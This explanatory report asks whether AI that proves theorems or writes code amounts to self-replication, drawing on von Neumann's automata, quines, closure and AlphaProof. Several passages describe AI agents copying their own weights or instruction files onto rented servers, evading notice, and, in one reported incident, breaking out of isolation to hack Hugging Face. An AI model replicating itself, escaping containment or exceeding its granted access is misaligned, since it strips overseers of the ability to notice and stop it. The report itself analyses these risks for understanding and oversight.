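# AI That Learns Mathematics or Programs Itself: Is It a Step Toward Self-Replication?

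## Why mathematics and self-programming raise the fear of self-replication

Self-replication means that an AI system produces a working copy of itself that can do the same in turn. The mathematician John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could do this. AI systems now prove new theorems and generate some of their own training tasks, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they write most of the code inside the companies that build them. These abilities have made von Neumann's question practical. Some researchers and commentators see them as early forms of machine reproduction, while others hold that proving, programming and learning have little to do with copying.

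The fear rests on a chain of inferences. A system that masters mathematics can find better algorithms for programs to use, one that writes programs can write its own code, and one that directs its own learning needs no teacher. A system with all three abilities would then need no people, and could copy and improve itself for as long as it had computers to run on. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, combined several of these steps in a talk in April 2025. According to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*, he expected AI to replace most programmers and surpass the best human mathematicians within a year, and said of computers that "they don't have to listen to us anymore".

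Whether skill at mathematics leads to better algorithms is an empirical question, and there is partial evidence that it does. AlphaDev, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, found more efficient ways to sort data, and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that real-world software now uses them. But AlphaDev searched for fast programs and proved no theorems, so its success shows that a machine can find new algorithms without showing how much skill at proof helps.

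A system that could write every program could also write the programs it consists of. No present system can write every program, so how much of its own code a given system can write has to be tested. The argument also covers only the smaller part of a language model, because most of the model is not a program that anyone wrote.

The word "teacher" suggests a misleading analogy with school. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, without studying any human games, and defeated the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. It had no teacher to imitate, but engineers had programmed in the rules of Go, which determined who won each game. Few subjects have such rules. Schmidt's statements show how loosely people use the term "self-improvement". In April 2025 he said that computers "are now doing self-improvement".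 In December, as The Harvard Crimson (2025) reported, he defined recursive self-improvement as a system "learning on its own" and added that "you have to tell it to learn".

To copy itself, a system needs access to its own files and a second place to run them. None of the three abilities guarantees either, and a system that is weak at mathematics may have both. The system could keep improving itself only if each round of improvement made the next one possible, and somebody has to measure whether it does.

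### How a language model is made and run

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as billions of numbers set more or less at random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or word fragment) with the actual one, and adjusts each number to make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting numbers, called weights, are stored in a file and determine how the model behaves. Engineers don't write the weights and can't read them as instructions.

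Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method unusually well because software can check answers quickly and easily. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, and a test suite runs a program and compares the results with the expected ones. Chan and colleagues credit recent progress in both fields partly to this kind of training, and contrast them with biology, where feedback from the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive. The abilities behind the present worry arrived together partly because they share a training method, which is a weaker connection than a shared tendency to reproduce.

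Running a finished model is called inference. A server program loads the weights onto processors, computes the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights don't change during this process, so an ordinary conversation doesn't permanently change the model. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, passes its output to a computer as commands, and returns the results to it as new text.

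*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. For an agent to work, the model server and the harness both had to be running. The weights and the harness code were in one folder. One of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has 72 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 144 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Running them takes more hardware than storing them, and the researchers used a machine with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors to run two agents at full precision.

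Producing new weights is a different task. Alibaba trained this model on 18 trillion tokens, and Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more. An agent that rewrites its harness changes its tools and working habits but not its weights. If it rewrites a training program instead, it doesn't change until a person or system obtains the processors and runs the training.

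### Replicating, improving, and improving the improver

Everyday software shows how different these processes are. A short script can copy its own file into another folder, where the copy can run and do the same. This is self-replication, whereas duplicating a photograph is not, because a person does the copying. After a thousand generations, the latest copy of the script works exactly as well as the original.

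Self-improvement means a system changes itself, or builds a successor, so that the result performs better. A database program does this in a small way when it times its own searches and adjusts its settings until the searches run faster. It does not copy itself or get better at adjusting settings.

In recursive self-improvement, each improved version is also better at making the next improvement. A compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, is a modest example. Suppose a compiler is written in the language it translates, and a programmer adds a new trick to it for producing faster code. The old compiler translates the new one, which produces faster code but still runs slowly itself. The new compiler then translates its own source, and the result both produces fast code and runs fast. Another round yields the same compiler, so the process stops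 until the programmer thinks of another trick. Recursion alone therefore does not guarantee runaway growth, which depends on where the new ideas come from and how much each of them adds.

The processes can also reinforce one another. A developer that runs a million copies of a good research agent can use them for research, and they may build a better agent. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems do expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. This scenario relies heavily on copying, but no agent has to copy itself unaided because the developer can start all the copies.

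### Good's argument and its return

The fear of machines that improve themselves comes from a paper by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to the note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good favored building one, and claimed in his opening sentence that human survival depends on doing so early. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was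 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The philosopher David Chalmers later laid out the steps in *The Singularity*. The first machine is better than people at design, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Because people designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. The argument does not involve copying, since each machine needs to build only one successor.

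If its premises are true, the argument shows that intelligence keeps rising, but not that it explodes. If the first improvement adds one unit, the next half a unit, the next a quarter and so on, every machine beats its predecessor, yet the total gain never reaches two units. An explosion also requires greater intelligence to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which is an empirical claim. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds the support for it weak. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his case cites computer hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains on problems such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction. This counts against explosions driven by hardware, but bears less directly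 on better algorithms and training methods, which are the focus of the current debate.

Good's argument has returned in that debate, with many AI systems in place of his single machine. Chan and colleagues, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe AI systems that take over a growing share of AI research and so produce better systems, which take over more of it. They consider an explosion possible but judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set one off. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes a similar view of its own work. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, says that Anthropic does not yet have a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and that such a system is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

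Warnings for the general public tend to merge self-improvement and self-replication. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) names coding, tool use and autonomous operation as abilities that could lead to recursive self-improvement and asks for limits on autonomous replication, though it concedes to sceptics that current models are unreliable and need a lot of resources. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, relays a warning from Anthropic that such a future is near, but finds the threat less novel than it seems. Public warnings also repeat Good's condition about control. Schmidt said in December 2024 that people should seriously think about unplugging a system once it starts to improve itself (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving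 AI*, argues more precisely that crossing the threshold of self-improvement is dangerous only when human control is missing.

### The dispute over copying

Pan and colleagues at Fudan make the most direct claim that replication leads to superiority. They call replication without human help "the essential step for AI to outsmart the human beings" and an early sign of AI systems going rogue. They told their two agents to replicate themselves, and each produced a running copy in at least half of its ten trials. They reason that one successful copy makes a chain of copies possible, and that a chain may grow into a population that takes over more computers and escapes control. They also cite the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement endorsed by many scientists and industry leaders, as warning that the ability to self-replicate and self-improve would be enough for AI to outsmart humanity. Even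 on that reading, the two abilities are sufficient together, which does not make replication essential, and Good concludes that AI would surpass humans without relying on replication.

Critics responded within days in Greg_Colbourn's (2024) forum thread, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Joseph Miller called the claim that self-replication is an essential step clearly false. He considered replication, as the paper defines it, "just another programming task" with no clear link to self-improvement, which he said would require much harder work and different knowledge. Will Howard added that computer viruses have long copied themselves and that the agents had ready-made scripts to run. The paper's own records support his point about the scripts. In one example, the agent finds a file that starts the harness and another that starts the model server.

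The critics are right on the logic, but an easy task can still be dangerous. The stronger part of the Fudan argument concerns control, since many copies are harder to switch off than one. Miller replied that a model would have to buy or break into new computers to spread, and that the models of the time seemed able to do neither. That second point is now out of date. Chan and colleagues describe how, in 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a test of hacking skills gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were after private information, so the incident is evidence that models can break into computers, but not that they spread. Miller was also worried about AI in general, and thought that developers had already passed the point at which it was responsible to keep improving it.

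### The order of the questions

Much of this disagreement comes from taking the questions in the wrong order, with the danger first and the facts afterwards. Someone who has to judge a claim of machine self-replication does better to ask:

1. What did the system produce: a theorem, a program, a copy of itself, or a better system?
2. What did people and the surroundings supply, such as the goal, the instructions, ready-made scripts, the verifier and the hardware?
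3. Can the product do the same again, without fresh help?
4. If the claim is about improvement, does the product perform better, and is it also better at making the next improvement?
5. Could people still notice the process and stop it?

One of Anthropic's regular tests illustrates these questions. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic's staff supply the starting code, the goal and the checks, and they decide when the test ends. The result is a faster training program, which cannot write another program, let alone copy Claude, so the test does not involve self-replication. A developer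 could use such speed-ups to build a successor, which would contribute to self-improvement, and the rising scores show that later models are better at producing them. But the scores are not evidence of recursion, because they do not show that Claude's own speed-ups caused the rise.

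## How to decide what counts as self-replication

Anthropic's speed-up test was an easy case because a faster training program is clearly not a copy of Claude. Other cases are harder to classify. An agent might copy its own weights using a script that a person wrote, copy a few pages of text but not the model, or write a program that spreads without copying the agent. Deciding these cases requires knowing what a self-reproducing machine consists of, which von Neumann worked out before anyone had built one.

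### A machine that carries its own description

*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966) starts from a puzzle that von Neumann presented at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced organisms much more complicated than their ancestors. But a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. Any machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of the other machine, plus rules for carrying out the plan, so each generation ought to be simpler than the last.

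To resolve the puzzle he imagined a machine floating in a container with an almost unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches, artificial muscles and devices that weld or cut. There are about a dozen kinds. The machine has three units. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine, coded on a chain of parts that works like punched tape, and builds that machine. The copier, B, duplicates any such chain. The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right moments and ties their products together. No unit can reproduce by itself, but the three can do so together once they carry a chain that describes A, B and C. If φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, the whole automaton is

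(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

and it reproduces in three steps:

1. C starts B, which uses up the description and makes three copies of it.
2. C starts A, which uses up one copy while it builds a new A + B + C from the loose parts.
3. C attaches one of the remaining copies to the new machine and cuts it loose. The parent keeps the other.

Von Neumann's own version made only two copies of the description. His editor, Arthur Burks, pointed out that this leaves the parent without one, so it cannot reproduce again. He noted that a third copy solves the problem.

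Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its description twice. One part, A, follows it as instructions, and another part, B, copies it without interpreting it. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy before they divide, though nobody knew the structure of DNA when von Neumann gave his lectures.

A common objection, recounted in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), is that such a machine is impossible because its description is part of it. A complete description would then have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Von Neumann's design avoids this regress because φ(A + B + C) describes only the three units, not itself. The copier duplicates the description for the offspring, and it doesn't need a description of what it copies.

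He later moved the machine onto an infinite grid of square cells, where he could compare its size with that of its description. If a machine fits into a rectangle of α by β cells, its description takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells, so the description can never fit inside the machine. For example, a machine 100 cells wide and 100 high has at most 10,000 cells, while its description needs at least 20,012. But a copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length, so the description can be kept beside the machine instead.

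Von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any machine X and only afterwards chose A + B + C as X, so the argument is not circular.

He also considered why the machine shouldn't inspect itself and copy what it finds. To inspect an active part, the copier has to prod it and watch how it reacts, which may set off changes elsewhere. A description doesn't change while the copier reads it. Similarly, copying a stored file on a computer is much easier than copying a running program.

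### A program that prints itself

Programs can use the same trick, and a theorem guarantees it. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved his recursion theorem in 1938. In plain words, for any task that a program can perform on the text of a program, there is a program that performs the task on its own text, without anyone giving it that text. The task might be to count the characters or to translate them into another language. If the task is simply to print the text, the result is a quine, a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. Every general-purpose programming language has quines. (The logician John Myhill later used the theorem to show that a machine can build a successor that proves more theorems than it does.)

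The blog post *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* gives a quine in Python with only two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. This text is the description. It outlines the whole program, with three special codes:

- `%r` marks a gap. Python fills it with another piece of text, quotation marks included, written exactly as a programmer would type it.
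- `\n` starts a new line.
- `%%` produces a single percent sign.

In the second line, `s % s` uses the `s` on the left as a template and puts the `s` on the right into its gap. Python first writes `s = `. It then replaces `%r` with the stored text in quotation marks, which completes the first line of the program. Next it starts a new line and writes `print(s % s)`, reducing `%%` to one percent sign. The output matches the source character for character.

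Each `s` in that expression is one use of the description. Python follows the codes in the left `s` to build the program, as von Neumann's constructor does, and copies the right `s` into the gap with its codes unchanged, as the copier does. The `print` line is the controller. There is no regress here either, because the stored text has the two characters `%r` where a copy of itself would go.

Programmers consider it cheating for a quine to open its own file and print the contents. An agent that copies its weights breaks this rule, but the rule doesn't matter for judging replication. The weight file still has both uses: the model server loads and runs it, and the operating system copies it without interpreting the numbers.

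Copying takes little intelligence. A two-line program called a quine can copy itself, but it can't solve problems or learn, and it has no information about the world. Von Neumann guessed that a machine would need millions of his simple parts to build another as complex as itself, but his design called for a constructor that could build any machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the view that such universality is "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone, and Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Christopher Langton with showing that a system can reproduce without it.

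A simple copying mechanism can reproduce something complex. Rosie (2000), in slides on a 1984 award speech by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, lists two properties of self-reproducing programs that Thompson stressed. Another program can easily write one, and each one also copies whatever else it contains. Von Neumann had made the second point by adding a further device, D, to the description, so that every generation also builds D. The ability to replicate therefore doesn't show how capable D is, since D could be as simple as a joke or as capable as a good hacker.

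An intelligent program can't necessarily replicate itself. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some programs, called quines, print their own text, but not that every program does. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a language model normally can't read its own weights, so a chatbot may be able to write a quine but not to output a copy of itself.

### What is the self?

Anyone judging whether an AI system has copied itself first has to decide what "itself" refers to. The three candidates differ enormously in size.

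| Candidate for the self | What the system must copy | What the copy must find at its destination |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 144 gigabytes for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | A harness, a model server, processors and power |
| Weights plus harness | The same file and some code | A model server, processors and power |
| Character files | About 50 kilobytes of text | An agent framework, a rented model, a small server and a way to pay |

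For most agents, the weights plus the harness are a better candidate for the unit of replication than the weights alone, and they are what the Fudan researchers' two agents copied. The weights are the obvious choice because they cost the most to produce, but a weight file on a disk does nothing by itself, like genes without a cell. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's remark that the genetic code script holds only a description of the executive function, not the function itself. If self-replication requires a copy that can copy itself in turn, the weights alone qualify only where a suitable harness is already in place.

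The third candidate became practical in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a handful of text files, including one named SOUL.md, that hold their character and instructions. A separate model does the thinking, usually one that a company runs in its data centre and rents out by the token. If the owner has given an agent a login to a cloud company, the agent can rent a server, download OpenClaw, copy its text files across and start the framework. The new agent has the same character and instructions, and if it also has the login, it can repeat the process. The files are almost three million times smaller than Qwen's weights, so the upload takes about a second.

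This is self-replication of an agent but not of a model, because both agents send their text to the same rented model and nobody has made a second copy of the weights. The difference matters for control because a company that rents out a model can cut off every agent that depends on it, while no supplier can cut off a model that runs from its own copied weights. An agent that is cut off may still be able to switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one. Small agents are also harder to notice, because a server that sends requests to a language model looks like thousands of ordinary web applications.

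A headline saying that an AI has copied itself can therefore be true of the agent but false of the model, so it should specify which was copied. The text-file agent also raises a problem that von Neumann saw in 1949, because its intelligence comes as a ready-made part.

### How much may the surroundings supply?

Freitas and Gilbreath quote the mathematician John Kemeny, who wrote in 1955 that neither a machine nor a human being can reproduce out of nothing. Every replicator therefore depends on a host environment, and anyone judging a system has to decide how much help it can receive and still count as self-replicating.

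Von Neumann warned that a poor choice of parts prevents us from studying self-replication at all. If the parts are as capable as living organisms, reproduction is trivial, and if they are single atoms, the theorist ends up studying physics instead. Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Self-reproduction can be trivial in software too. In 1994 an empty file, entered as the world's smallest self-reproducing program, won a prize for the worst abuse of the rules in a contest for obscure code. Von Neumann admitted that no rigorous rule separates a fair choice of parts from an unfair one, and left the decision to common sense.

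In biology, something can count as replicating even if it depends on other organisms. Hintze notes that human beings need a mate and essential amino acids that their bodies can't make. A virus needs far more, because the cell it infects provides the building blocks, the metabolism and the copying machinery, but biologists still say that viruses replicate. Computer viruses and worms depend on their hosts just as heavily, since neither can make a processor or an operating system. A computer virus inserts its code into other programs and runs when somebody runs them. A worm is a complete program that spreads across a network by itself, often through a security flaw. Both can still be hard to get rid of. In 2021 police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a widespread malicious program, but it was spreading again within a year.

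Engineers have a way to measure dependence. In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself. A 100-ton "seed" would land, mine the lunar soil, and turn it into more factory. The study, which Freitas and Gilbreath edited, took closure as its fundamental problem: does the factory's output cover everything the factory consists of? The team distinguished three kinds:

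- Matter closure: the system can make and assemble all of its parts.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build itself.
- Information closure: it can direct and control the whole process.

Adding a machine to make a missing part may not achieve closure, because that machine has parts of its own that must also be made. Suppose a design has N parts, and making each part requires r new parts on average. Those rN parts require r²N more, and so on. The total is N(1 + r + r² + …), or N/(1 − r) if r is less than one. The number of parts doubles at r = 0.5 and grows tenfold at r = 0.9. If r is one or more, the list of parts never ends and full closure is impossible.

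Even where full closure is possible, producing the last few percent of the material takes much more soil. The team calculated that a lunar factory could get more than 90 percent of the material for each kilogram of new factory by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Reaching 100 percent would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one with the 84 elements that American industry used. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and ship the rest from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", and the study's examples include ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics.

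AI systems have zero matter closure and zero energy closure, because none makes its own chips, which the lunar factory would also have imported, or generates its own power. Only information closure is within reach, because weights, harness and commands are all data that software can copy and issue. Requiring full closure would rule out every AI system, but it would also rule out every virus. It is more useful to let a system rely on existing hardware, power and general-purpose software, and to list these dependencies. The list also shows where people could intervene, since whoever controls the chips or the electricity can stop the copying.

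But the host mustn't do the replicator's work for it. In his experiments with small models that rebuild themselves, Hintze applied a good rule for this, which is that the environment treats every organism alike and never determines what its offspring will be. An operating system meets the rule because its copy command works equally well on any file. A person who picks out a model's weights, moves them to a second machine and starts them doesn't meet it. A ready-made script that names the files and does all the copying also fails if the agent only has to start it, although much depends on how many steps the script leaves to the agent.

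One test for self-replication is whether a copy would still appear if the system were replaced with an inert file of the same size and everything else stayed the same. If it would, the copying is no evidence of self-replication. A company's nightly backup fails this test because it would copy the inert file just as it copies the weights. A developer starting a thousand instances of a chatbot to serve its customers fails for the same reason. A computer virus passes because a file of random characters wouldn't infect anything.

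### Do the copies have to vary?

Crystals grow by adding layers with the same pattern, so a loose definition of self-reproduction would cover them. Von Neumann thought nobody would accept this result. To exclude crystals, he suggested requiring that a self-reproducing system also be able to undergo mutations that its offspring inherit.

His machine passes because it has a separate description. Most random changes disrupt reproduction. A fault in the parent's copier or controller usually stops it from reproducing properly, and a fault in the part of the description that covers A, B or C usually produces a sterile offspring. But if the change falls in the part that covers the extra device D, the offspring builds an altered D and can still reproduce, passing on the mutation it inherited.

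Hintze uses this requirement to ask whether language models could be alive. On the Darwinian definition, life needs reproduction, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in how successfully they reproduce. A model that copies its weight file reproduces, but it can't evolve, because a correct copy is identical to the original and so there is no variation to inherit. Unlike a language model, no organism can copy itself without errors, although selection tends to lower mutation rates because most mutations do harm. Bus schedules are the opposite case, because they don't copy themselves but engineers improve them through simulated variation and selection.

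An agent defined by text files comes closer to Darwinian evolution than one that copies its weights, because it can edit its own instructions and any later copies inherit the edits. If some edits help an agent find servers or avoid notice, agents with those edits will become more common, even if nobody planned it.

Hintze's requirement suits his question but is too strict for this report. A system that made exact copies of itself on one computer after another would be replicating by any ordinary standard, and people would want to know about it. Variation is better treated as a separate finding because it affects what happens later. A defence that stops one exact copy should stop all of them in the same situation, but some members of a varied population may get through. This difference matters less for AI than for viruses, because a capable agent may find a way around an obstacle during a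 single run, without any change to its weights.

Variation doesn't mean improvement. Von Neumann listed the evolution of more efficient machines as a separate question, which he didn't fully answer because he had no precise definition of "efficient".

### A checklist, and three cases

The three choices turn the general questions about what a system made, and with whose help, into five that fit claims of replication:

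1. What is the self? Name the files or parts that the system has to copy.
2. Does the copy work, and can it make a further copy? The best evidence is a grandchild.
3. Would the copy have appeared if an inert file had stood in the system's place?
4. What did the host environment supply, and who could withdraw it?
5. Do changes in a parent pass to its descendants?

A system replicates if it produces a working copy of itself and not just an inert file. How people could stop it depends on its host, and it could evolve only if its copies inherit changes.

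| | Copied file | Computer virus | Chatbot that writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self | The contents of the file | The code of the virus | The weights and the harness |
| A working copy that copies itself again? | No | Yes | No, the product is a different program |
| Would the copy appear anyway? | Yes, a person makes it | No | There is no copy |
| What the host supplies | Everything, including the decision to copy | Programs to infect, people who run them, an operating system and hardware | A model server, hardware and power |
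| Do changes pass to descendants? | Yes, if a person edits the file | Yes, if the altered virus still works | There are no descendants |
| Verdict | Not a self-replicator | A self-replicator | Not a self-replicator |

A large number of copies does not prove that a model has replicated itself. People may download an open-weight model a million times, but this is not self-replication, because people make the copies.

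The chatbot is easier to misjudge, because its output may well replicate. If a user asks for a quine and runs it, the quine reproduces its own text. If a criminal gets the chatbot to write a worm, the worm may spread around the world, but it copies only itself, and the chatbot remains on its developer's servers. The chatbot can replicate itself only when it runs in a harness that can read its weight file and start programs on a machine able to hold it. Then the code it writes can produce a second chatbot, which can write the same code again.

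## How to judge a system that proves theorems

A theorem prover fails the test for self-replication because a proof contains neither the weights nor the harness of the system that found it. The claim that a prover could improve itself is more serious. Programs are mathematical objects, and people have proved theorems about them for decades. A system that could prove facts about any program could also prove facts about itself, and might use them to build a better system. The strength of this argument depends on how provers work, which theorems they have proved, and what a machine can prove about itself.

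### How an automated prover works

Mathematicians who write for one another skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof assistant allows no skipping. In Lean, the user first states the theorem in a formal language and then gives a series of tactics, which are commands that settle a goal or turn it into simpler ones. This is a complete proof that if P is true and Q is true, then "P and Q" is true:

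```
theorem both (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hQ : Q) : P ∧ Q := by
  constructor
  · exact hP
  · exact hQ
```

The first line names the two assumptions, `hP` and `hQ`, and gives the goal, P ∧ Q. The tactic `constructor` splits this goal into two, P and Q, and each `exact` line proves one of them from an assumption. If you swapped `hP` and `hQ` in the last two lines, Lean would reject the proof, because `hQ` doesn't prove P.

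Because Lean checks every step, a language model can be useful even if most of the steps it proposes are wrong, since a bad guess only wastes computing time. Lean's results can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), a model writes a group of complete proofs of the same statement, Lean checks each one, and the training program compares each result with the group's average. If an accepted proof scores 1, a rejected one scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each accepted proof then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each rejected one gets about −0.58. Training makes the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This is probably why *Leanabell-Prover*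 used only training problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 tries.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof builds its proofs one tactic at a time. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The score was equivalent to a silver medal, according to Nature Asia (2025), the press office of the journal that published the full method in November 2025. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, credit AlphaProof with solving three of the four problems, including the hardest in the contest.

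*AlphaProof and the IMO* describes the core of the system as AlphaZero, the algorithm behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is a text that lists the current assumptions and goals, a move is a tactic, and Lean enforces the rules. Each move subtracts one point, so the shortest proof scores highest. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. The small proof above uses three tactics but loses only two points, because `constructor` splits the goal into two branches of one tactic each, and only one branch counts.

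For each position, a neural network estimates the probability of each possible next tactic and how many points AlphaProof will lose in the rest of the proof. Neither estimate is reliable enough alone, so AlphaProof combines them with a search. As Chen and Jiang explain, the search builds a tree of positions by repeating the same cycle. It follows a promising or little-explored path to the end of the tree, gets several tactics from the network to try there, runs them in Lean, and passes the network's estimate of the new positions back up the path. When a proof splits into several goals, the search works first on the one that looks hardest, since every goal needs a proof and proving the easy ones is useless if the hard one is hopeless.

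The network first trained on a large amount of code and mathematical text, and then on proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics. Reinforcement learning needed many more problems than people had formalised, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving. The training program favoured problems that the system solved only sometimes or had not yet solved, and used successful proofs to adjust the network.

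For olympiad problems that are still too hard, AlphaProof trains on variants of the problem. A language model generates simpler versions, generalisations, analogous problems and versions with slightly different assumptions. AlphaProof then runs reinforcement learning on this small collection and the original problem, sometimes for several days. This can help because a technique that works on an easier version may also work on the original. AlphaProof starts from the general network each time, so what it learns about one problem does not carry over to the next.

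AlphaProof improves itself in a limited sense. A better network solves harder problems, and their proofs become training data for a still better network. But engineers wrote the training program, and the network can't change that program, the search or the rules of Lean. AlphaProof also never applies its theorems to its own design. The training program adjusts the weights because Lean accepted a proof, whether the proof is about prime numbers or inequalities, so AlphaProof gets better through practice, much as a chess program does.

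Training AlphaProof also takes a lot of computation. Chen and Jiang put the main training at tens of thousands of days on one of Google's specialised processors, and the extra training for a single problem at several more. They add that AlphaProof succeeds mainly on contest problems, where Mathlib already contains the necessary concepts, while research often requires new ones.

### What AI had proved by late 2026

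Other systems have since gone beyond contest problems to research problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two provers, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard exam for undergraduates. AxiomProver and a third system, Aristotle, have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

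Scores on harder tests rose quickly during 2026. In June the best model solved 6 of the 10 problems in First Proof, which the models had not seen before, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) concluded that AI still fell short of the best mathematicians. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score was about 5 percent when the test launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the test saturated.

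Open problems, which have no answer key, have now replaced tests. On 8 September OpenAI released what it called a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. An unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to OpenAI's figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

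OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that they also include a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis.

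Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the whole collection. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. One proof had a sign error, and the other two papers depended on that proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) counts another 14 that OpenAI revised. These 17 papers are about 2 percent of the collection, but this isn't an error rate, because most of the remaining papers have not had the same scrutiny.

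Lean has checked part of the rest. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. The other 58 percent depend on arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, which only expert readers can judge, and reading them is slow. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them.

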